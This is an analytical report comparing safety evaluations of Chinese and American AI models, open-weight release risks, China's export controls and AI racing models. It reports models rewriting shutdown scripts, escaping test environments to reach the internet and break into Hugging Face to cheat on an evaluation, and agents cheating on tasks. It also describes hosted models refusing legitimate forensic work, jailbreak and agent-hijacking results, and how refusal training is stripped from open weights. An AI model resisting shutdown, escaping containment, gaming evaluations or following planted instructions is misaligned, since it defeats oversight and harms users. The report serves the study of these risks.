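In a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, the American and Chinese models differed far more in how often they refused tasks than in ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in "dual-use" biology, which can serve medicine as well as weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber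 test. An attacker might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, despite it being less capable.

GLM-5.2 might still refuse some requests, despite SaferAI's result. Many dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to a vaccine researcher or a security team. The unfinished test also shows how refusals can hide a model's abilities, a problem Shanghai AI Laboratory had encountered in biology.

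### Three answers about DeepSeek V4 Pro

Outsiders have tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in all three ways. CAISI measured the ability of the April 2026 version on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

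p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then put ability on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

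CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. Performance varied widely by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 32% of the cyber tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. It didn't report on refusals or on V4 Pro's behaviour as an agent.

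FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, tested the April version's refusals with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). V4 Pro refused every direct request, but attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field, and the model kept nearly all of its ability. One weakness was already publicly known from the previous model, and DeepSeek had not fixed it.

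FAR.AI's figures measure how often the model complied, not whether a novice could have carried out what it described. That depends on the model's ability and on practical obstacles outside the conversation.

DeepSeek then commissioned an outside assessment of the version it released in August. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, compares this version with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and its own predecessor in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It begins to fill the gap in published tests that SemiAnalysis found in September.

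V4 Pro was less capable than both the best closed model and the best open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might make some laboratory troubleshooting easier for people without the necessary knowledge.

The August version was substantially safer than the April one on refusals, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to it. Extra guardrails around the model recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With those guardrails, V4 Pro matched or outperformed the comparable open models.

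The behaviour results are the hardest to interpret. V4 Pro had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI also found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might treat the scenario as a puzzle and do something it wouldn't do in a real system. The 40% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown in real use, though it is good evidence that the model can do so.

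Concordia AI tested the model only through an online interface. Its own framework for open-weight models recommends training the weights further for harmful tasks, but Concordia AI did not do this, so the assessment may understate what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

### Other tests by the American and British governments

CAISI's first published evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, a May update called R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

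CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that lead an agent away from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This result is more about security than loss of control, because a hijacked agent isn't pursuing a goal of its own. But for a company that lets an agent read its email, hijacking may be a greater practical danger than a chatbot answering a forbidden question.

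R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. But all three are now old, so the 94% figure does not measure current Chinese models.

Later CAISI evaluations dealt less with safeguards. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship. The model solved 40.0% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing in only one language can miss much of a model's behaviour.

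In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

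Because K3 complied with the test requests, its ability was easier to measure than that of a model that refuses. K3 is therefore similar to GLM-5.2, less skilled than the leading models and less resistant to misuse. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how K3 would respond to requests about biology.

### CAICT's grades for coding models

The most detailed results from state-run tests in China concern models that write code. In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to Concordia AI.

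In misuse tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

A model that can write working attack code may still fail to carry out a successful attack. PACEbench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions, tests whether models can attack networks of several machines with real defences. None of the seven leading models it tested in 2025 could get past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The result is a reason not to read too much into CAICT's 32.7%, but it is less useful as a guide to present danger because models have improved a great deal since then.

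CAICT's overall grades also combine misuse with malfunctions, such as faulty code and invented facts, so a customer can't tell from a "high risk" label whether a model is dangerous or merely unreliable. The detailed results for the two high-risk models omit their names.

CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content-security risk. CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it, according to ChinAI. CAICT's general safety benchmark began in April 2024 with questions on topics such as a model's desire for power, but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that the early 2025 update covered only hallucination, or false statements. All 15 models in that update hallucinated more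 than 10% of the time.

None of the published results covers biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising, because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of such risks. CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT invited companies to register models and products for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme included coding models again, along with AI smartphones, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to take part, but those that expect a bad result can stay away.

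### Concordia AI's risk monitor

In 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a platform that repeats the same tests on new models, because the results of single tests soon go out of date. It began with models from 15 developers in China and abroad and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

The monitor gives each model two scores in each area. The Capability Score comes from tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and the Safety Score comes from tests of things like refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and honesty. A Risk Index combines the two, so that risk rises with capability and falls with safety. This is sensible because a dangerous skill matters less if users can't easily reach it. But a very capable, well-guarded model can get the same index as a fairly weak one with almost no safeguards, even though the developer of the weaker model could improve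 it more easily.

Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which contains every model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Take three invented models:

| Model | Capability Score | Safety Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | Yes, because no model is more capable |
| B | 70 | 50 | Yes, because the only more capable model is safer |
| C | 60 | 60 | No, because B is more capable and less safe |

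Model A is on the frontier even though it has the best safety score of the three. Regulators can therefore use the list to decide which models to look at first, but it can include both a leading model with strong safeguards and a less advanced one with weak safeguards.

The first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered the year to the third quarter of 2025. Over that year, the highest Risk Index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Most models on the frontier were reasoning models, because these were much more capable than others but about equally safe. In one biology test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused less than 20%.

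The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in cyber, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Open and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although the very best models were mostly closed.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By 12 August it had reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. Both findings can be true, because the index can rise despite better safeguards if dangerous capabilities grow faster. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and a new version can change the scale as well as the models tested, so the August rise is hard to compare with the increases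 of 17% to 50% a year earlier.

### Two American companies and everyone else

In most of these tests, the American models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was true of all four American models in CAISI's 2025 study and of those in its evaluations of K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with one model from each company, and Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests can't show whether Chinese developers are unusually weak on safety or OpenAI and Anthropic are unusually strong.

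Tests with a wider range of American models support the second explanation, at least for misuse. In Concordia AI's 2025 results, GPT and Claude were the only families that stayed at low risk in every area, and the only ones that consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks. The loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok rose sharply.

FAR.AI reached a similar result by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports testing four American models with several hundred thousand automated prompts.

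| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyber alone |

The test included no Chinese model, so it can't be used to rank Grok against DeepSeek. It does show that a model from an American developer can be poorly protected. FAR.AI warned that its figures apply to attackers using its own tools, and that an expert could find more ways past the safeguards.

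Google has since released newer models, and the gap appears smaller in the latest figures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American testing company Gray Swan runs with private questions, estimates the chance that a single attack gets a model to help with a weapon. For biological weapons it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, all released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 47% of the time against Neon and 25% against Astra. In Gray Swan's public competition that month, the easiest of 24 models to break came from Nvidia, another American company.

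Chinese models also differ from one another. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran published safety tests on four models in 2026. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 59.0 |

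In Ubicloud's tests, Kimi K2.6 scored almost as well as Claude, and only DeepSeek was far behind. These results are better evidence that Moonshot outperforms DeepSeek on easy tests than that it matches Anthropic. Ubicloud used small selections from well-known benchmarks, and V4 Pro's score of 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's near-total success against it. Kimi's score of 100 may be no more reliable, since developers can train against published attacks.

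The two leaders stand out much less in tests of how models behave on their own. During July and August 2026, according to Last Week in AI, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all reached the live internet during evaluations meant to contain them. Good refusal training evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits. Gray Swan did, however, find large differences in how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These results favour OpenAI over Google but don't show how the Chinese developers compare.

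The claim about two companies is largely right for resistance to misuse in 2025 and the first half of 2026. It is weaker for late 2026, when Google's results look closer, and little evidence supports it on loss of control.

### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in selling American AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. The study also covered price and popularity, which have more to do with trade than with danger. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's V4 Pro report showed a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady one.

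Politicians have since made more use of such results. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks adopted because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The report recommends building an American alternative and argues that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That is possible, and TC260 has raised a similar worry about models in general, but this argument means that a good test result would do little to change the committee's view.

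There are reasons to trust CAISI's numbers more than the statements around them. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones.

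Political pressure could affect what CAISI publishes more easily than what it measures. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped releasing results on censorship in Chinese models. He also cited reports that CAISI had lost two leaders within months and that officials had blocked some of its assessments. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but his complaint is the opposite of The Decoder's, since he accuses CAISI of telling the public too little about Chinese models' faults.

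Chinese testers have conflicts of interest too. CAICT works under the ministry responsible for the industry it grades, and withholding names protects the companies. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to assess V4 Pro and could not change or veto the findings, but Concordia still has a reason to be tactful if it hopes for more commissions.

Results that go against a tester's interest deserve extra weight. CAICT reported that Chinese coding models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks, and Concordia AI told its client that safety scores fell by 40 points or more, though neither had much reason to report this. Both results support what the American testers CAISI and FAR.AI found about DeepSeek. Concordia AI also agrees with CAISI that V4 Pro is less capable than the leading American models, although by DeepSeek's own figures the April version was close to them. So the foreign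 findings of weak safeguards and lower ability are unlikely to be mere propaganda.

The testers agree less about how large the gap in ability is and whether it is growing. Their evidence on loss of control doesn't yet support many conclusions, because few of them have tested for it on the same models. The shutdown result for V4 Pro comes from one organisation, using a scenario that the model often recognised as a test.

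## What changes when model weights are released

Most of the safeguards on a hosted chatbot stop working once other people run the model themselves. Most Chinese developers still publish their weights because openness brings them users and trust that they would struggle to win otherwise, and because the Chinese government has encouraged it. But since October 2026, the government has required companies to register exports of the most advanced AI technology beforehand, and it has proposed licences for some models.

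### Why developers give their models away

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from paid access. He said openness was also the only way into the American market, where customers would not use a service run by a Chinese company ("people just don't accept your API"). A customer who downloads the weights can keep all data in-house, and the developer can't cut off access. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Li's remarks as evidence that companies have their own reasons for openness, apart from any push by the state.

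Open release also suits companies with few chips, which struggle to serve users while training their next model. Once the weights are public, hosting companies elsewhere can supply the chips, and Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of those companies' revenue. Outside developers improve the models at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. The attention DeepSeek received also showed other start-ups that an open model could attract investors and staff, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

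Adoption has been fast. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. By that autumn, about 70% of all adapted models on the site were based on a Chinese model, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. These counts don't measure use, since a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a national project, but some of the projects are large. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek-V3, with some government funding, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen. In October, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, which gives programmers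 access to many companies' models.

The Chinese state benefits too, because government offices, banks and the military can use the weights to run a model offline and train it further on classified data. Several provinces have offered to halve cloud providers' electricity bills, though this helps AI companies in general, not just open developers. Stanford HAI judged in December 2025 that state support had played a substantial role in the success of open models but might not last.

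Companies can also change course for commercial reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, released the weights of its 3.8 "Max" model, and then kept its newest flagship closed. Webster thinks the first decision was probably commercial, because Alibaba wants customers to use its large cloud service. Other developers may also find releasing weights less attractive if they get enough chips to serve their own customers.

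### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Comes with the weights, but the user can remove it |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer runs and updates them | Absent, unless whoever runs the model adds some |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for suspicious patterns | The developer sees nothing |
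| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | There is no account to close |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose to update |
| Gaps in hazardous knowledge | Remain | Remain until someone trains the model to fill them |

Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove refusal training by training the model a little further. The only lasting safeguard in the table is therefore the model's lack of harmful knowledge, and a determined user can weaken that too.

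Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own hardware. The host can filter, monitor and ban users as the original developer would, but it decides for itself whether to do so. An attacker can look for the most careless host, or rent chips and run the model directly.

The loss of monitoring also makes misuse of open models harder to study. The developer of a hosted model can count attempts at misuse and see which ones got past its safeguards. Misuse of a downloaded copy usually becomes known only if it causes visible harm or the police find the computer. A lack of reported disasters is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

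### The case for openness

Chinese officials could stop open releases, so they have evidently judged the risks acceptable so far. One argument that the risks are acceptable is that harm arises mostly in services offered to the public, which the filing rules already cover. A dissident with a downloaded model would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Webster thinks officials are probably right to be confident about this. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because someone who wants a model's help in a laboratory doesn't need to reach the public.

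Another argument is that the size of the most capable open models limits the risk of releasing them. Running one at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a data centre is easier to find than a laptop. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run such models on a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has the computing power, the engineer said, but already has stronger models of its own.

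That argument applies better to large operations than to a single attacker, who doesn't need full capacity. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.4 terabytes in their 4-bit format, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips can hold them. Renting those chips would cost $36 an hour at $2 each, the rate DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of V3. The attacker would need somewhat more memory to do useful work, but not millions of dollars. Renting leaves records, but they help only if the rental company checks its customers.

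Hosting costs also fall as models improve. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash five months after V4 Pro. The two models' base versions performed roughly equally, but V4.1 Flash uses a third as many parameters to generate each token. A model that needs a data centre when it comes out may therefore have a much cheaper equivalent within a year.

Chinese experts have also told Webster that, because American models are ahead, the Americans will probably meet any extraordinary danger first, and China would then have time to block its own next release. This argument makes sense for dangers that come from capability alone, such as an agent that escapes its test environment. It is weaker for misuse, because the leading American models are closed and have safeguards, so the first model to give unmonitored attackers a particular skill could well be Chinese.

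### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, when they escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for information to help them cheat in an evaluation, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

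Hugging Face did not know at first who the intruder was. Its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading models on commercial services, including Anthropic's Fable 5. But the logs were full of real attack commands, and the services blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to reconstruct the timeline, trace the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data within the company's systems.

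The disclosure describes the Chinese model as a tool for forensic analysis, although Mint's headline credits it with stopping the attack. The incident is still good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a defender during an emergency. GLM-5.2's advantage came partly from its weak refusals, which SaferAI also found in its tests and which would help an attacker just as much. Hugging Face also had the machines and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which most hospitals and small firms lack.

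A closed developer could offer similar help by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. The defenders would need that access before an attack and would have to send sensitive evidence to another company. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house.

### Recoverable in China, permanent abroad

The Chinese case for openness depends heavily on the state's power over services inside China. If an open model turns out to be dangerous, regulators can order Chinese platforms to stop offering it and cut off services built on it, but they can't do this in other countries. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing the weights would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. Cheung and Wang add that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the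 regulator can see where they went.

Misuse of released weights could hurt China as well as other countries. A foreign criminal could use a Chinese model against Chinese companies, and a disaster abroad involving such a model could damage China's reputation. Webster compares the possible recriminations to those over the Covid pandemic. But he doubts that one more capable model would greatly change how vulnerable China feels, because foreign governments can already spy on and sabotage its networks. To gain much from a new model, an attacker would also need skill, money and a motive.

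Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules for the most dangerous models. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would file ordinary open technology with the authorities and submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls. In principle, they would not open-source technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would ban releasing any weights that someone could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons.

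None of this is law yet. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for security and controllability. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two. TC260 has begun to draft standards for how developers release and reuse open models.

### The October 2026 export controls

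China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Some would need an export licence and others could not be exported.

A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that met any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

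- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The third condition could cover many more models, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count and includes measures such as usage.

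The effect depends on how the model leaves China. The commerce ministry explained the main cases in answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

| How foreigners get a model that meets the conditions | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or the developer's interface for other software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
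| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Through a new open release | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As a full installation on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says that companies with automatic licences will be able to export almost as soon as they report. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, but licensing would also let them delay or block a release later.

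The conditions for large models are based on size and success rather than danger. ChinaTalk considers these conditions mainly a way to protect intellectual property. A small model that could help someone make a pathogen might meet none of them. None of the AI entries Akin lists mentions biological or chemical weapons.

The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technology, so a company would have no legal way to publish the weights of a model covered by the ban. It is less clear whether officials would apply the ban to a general-purpose model that has this capability among many others.

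The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, so the requirement doesn't yet seem to be much of an obstacle.

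### Between full release and none

A developer can delay the release of the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. A delay is useful if defenders can use the time, and in cybersecurity they can repair the flaws the model has found. Against biological threats, better vaccines or screening of DNA orders would take far longer than two weeks. A delay of several months would also let the developer see whether similar American models had caused trouble, but by then competitors might have overtaken the model. There is little public evidence of how much harm such delays have prevented.

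Another option is to give access only to selected partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which had found long-standing flaws in widely used software, to let trusted organisations strengthen their defences before the company released a less capable version to the public. A developer can still monitor use if partners run the model on its service, but it loses much of that control if it gives them the weights, because a single leak would make them public. Chinese companies may soon have to make this choice. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by the American think tank IAPS that China will have a model as capable as Mythos by February 2027.

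Removing hazardous knowledge before release is the only one of these measures that still protects a downloaded copy. The best Chinese evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot used this method to make the model weaker at hacking, but it could still do most of the tasks in the company's test. Removal may work better against biological weapons, which require more specialised facts, but Moonshot's test covered only hacking. Removal also hurts defenders, since a model that knew little about attacks would have been less useful to Hugging Face.

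## How competition affects the resources given to safety

Competition partly explains why Chinese developers do much less work on frontier risks than on content security. Delaying a release, testing a model for dangerous knowledge and removing that knowledge all use a developer's time or chips, or lose it customers. A competitor that skips these steps avoids those losses. But competition can't be the whole reason, because the same companies do a great deal of content-security work while competing just as hard.

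### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

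Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much worse a rival's win is for it than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team has two options:

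1. It can let the leader win. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can expect s(1 − e).
2. It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It can then expect slightly less than s − Δ.

Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
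|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

With e = 1, a lead that shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.1. More teams also make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With e still at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

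Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the danger. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Chinese developers are in the more dangerous situation because public rankings show their capabilities. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a newer paper that models two firms sharing a risk of disaster, finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, which is a reason to want more openness.

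In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback.

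The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players took as many risks when the chance of a setback could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The effect in the paper's title is less certain, because a player's position in the race was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment is modest evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

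### How well the model fits Chinese developers

In the race model, the first team to finish takes everything, so only its precautions matter. A careless team in second place does no harm because it never finishes. Most Chinese developers are behind the American leaders, but they already have finished products, customers and investors. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported that DeepSeek's first fundraising valued it at about $52 billion. A language model that ranks tenth can also help an attacker who downloads it. The race model is therefore a better guide to how a close Chinese rival might affect OpenAI or Anthropic than to how Moonshot or Z.ai decides what to test.

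The model also assumes that safety work never helps a developer compete. In practice some of it does, since an agent that cheats during training is a worse product. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that the company's focus on safety had helped it win big business customers.

The model also doesn't include a regulator. This is plainly wrong for content security, because a Chinese company can't open a chatbot to the public until officials accept it, but nearly right for frontier risks, because no Chinese rule sets a minimum.

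*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally, which gives each of them a strong reason to avoid one. This makes the model too optimistic, because most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the company whose AI had helped the attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a market failure, because companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people or is hard to trace. Even a company with no competitors would have less reason to prevent such harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore separates the effect of competition from the effect of imposing risk on others.

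Enmity is hard to measure, but Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek discussed something close to it in leaked remarks to investors in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that institutional investors in DeepSeek had confirmed its contents. Liang said that history would abandon a company that tried to keep all the gains from AI for itself. If he meant it, DeepSeek's enmity is fairly low. Yet DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, so low enmity evidently isn't enough to make a company publish one.

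### Chips and time

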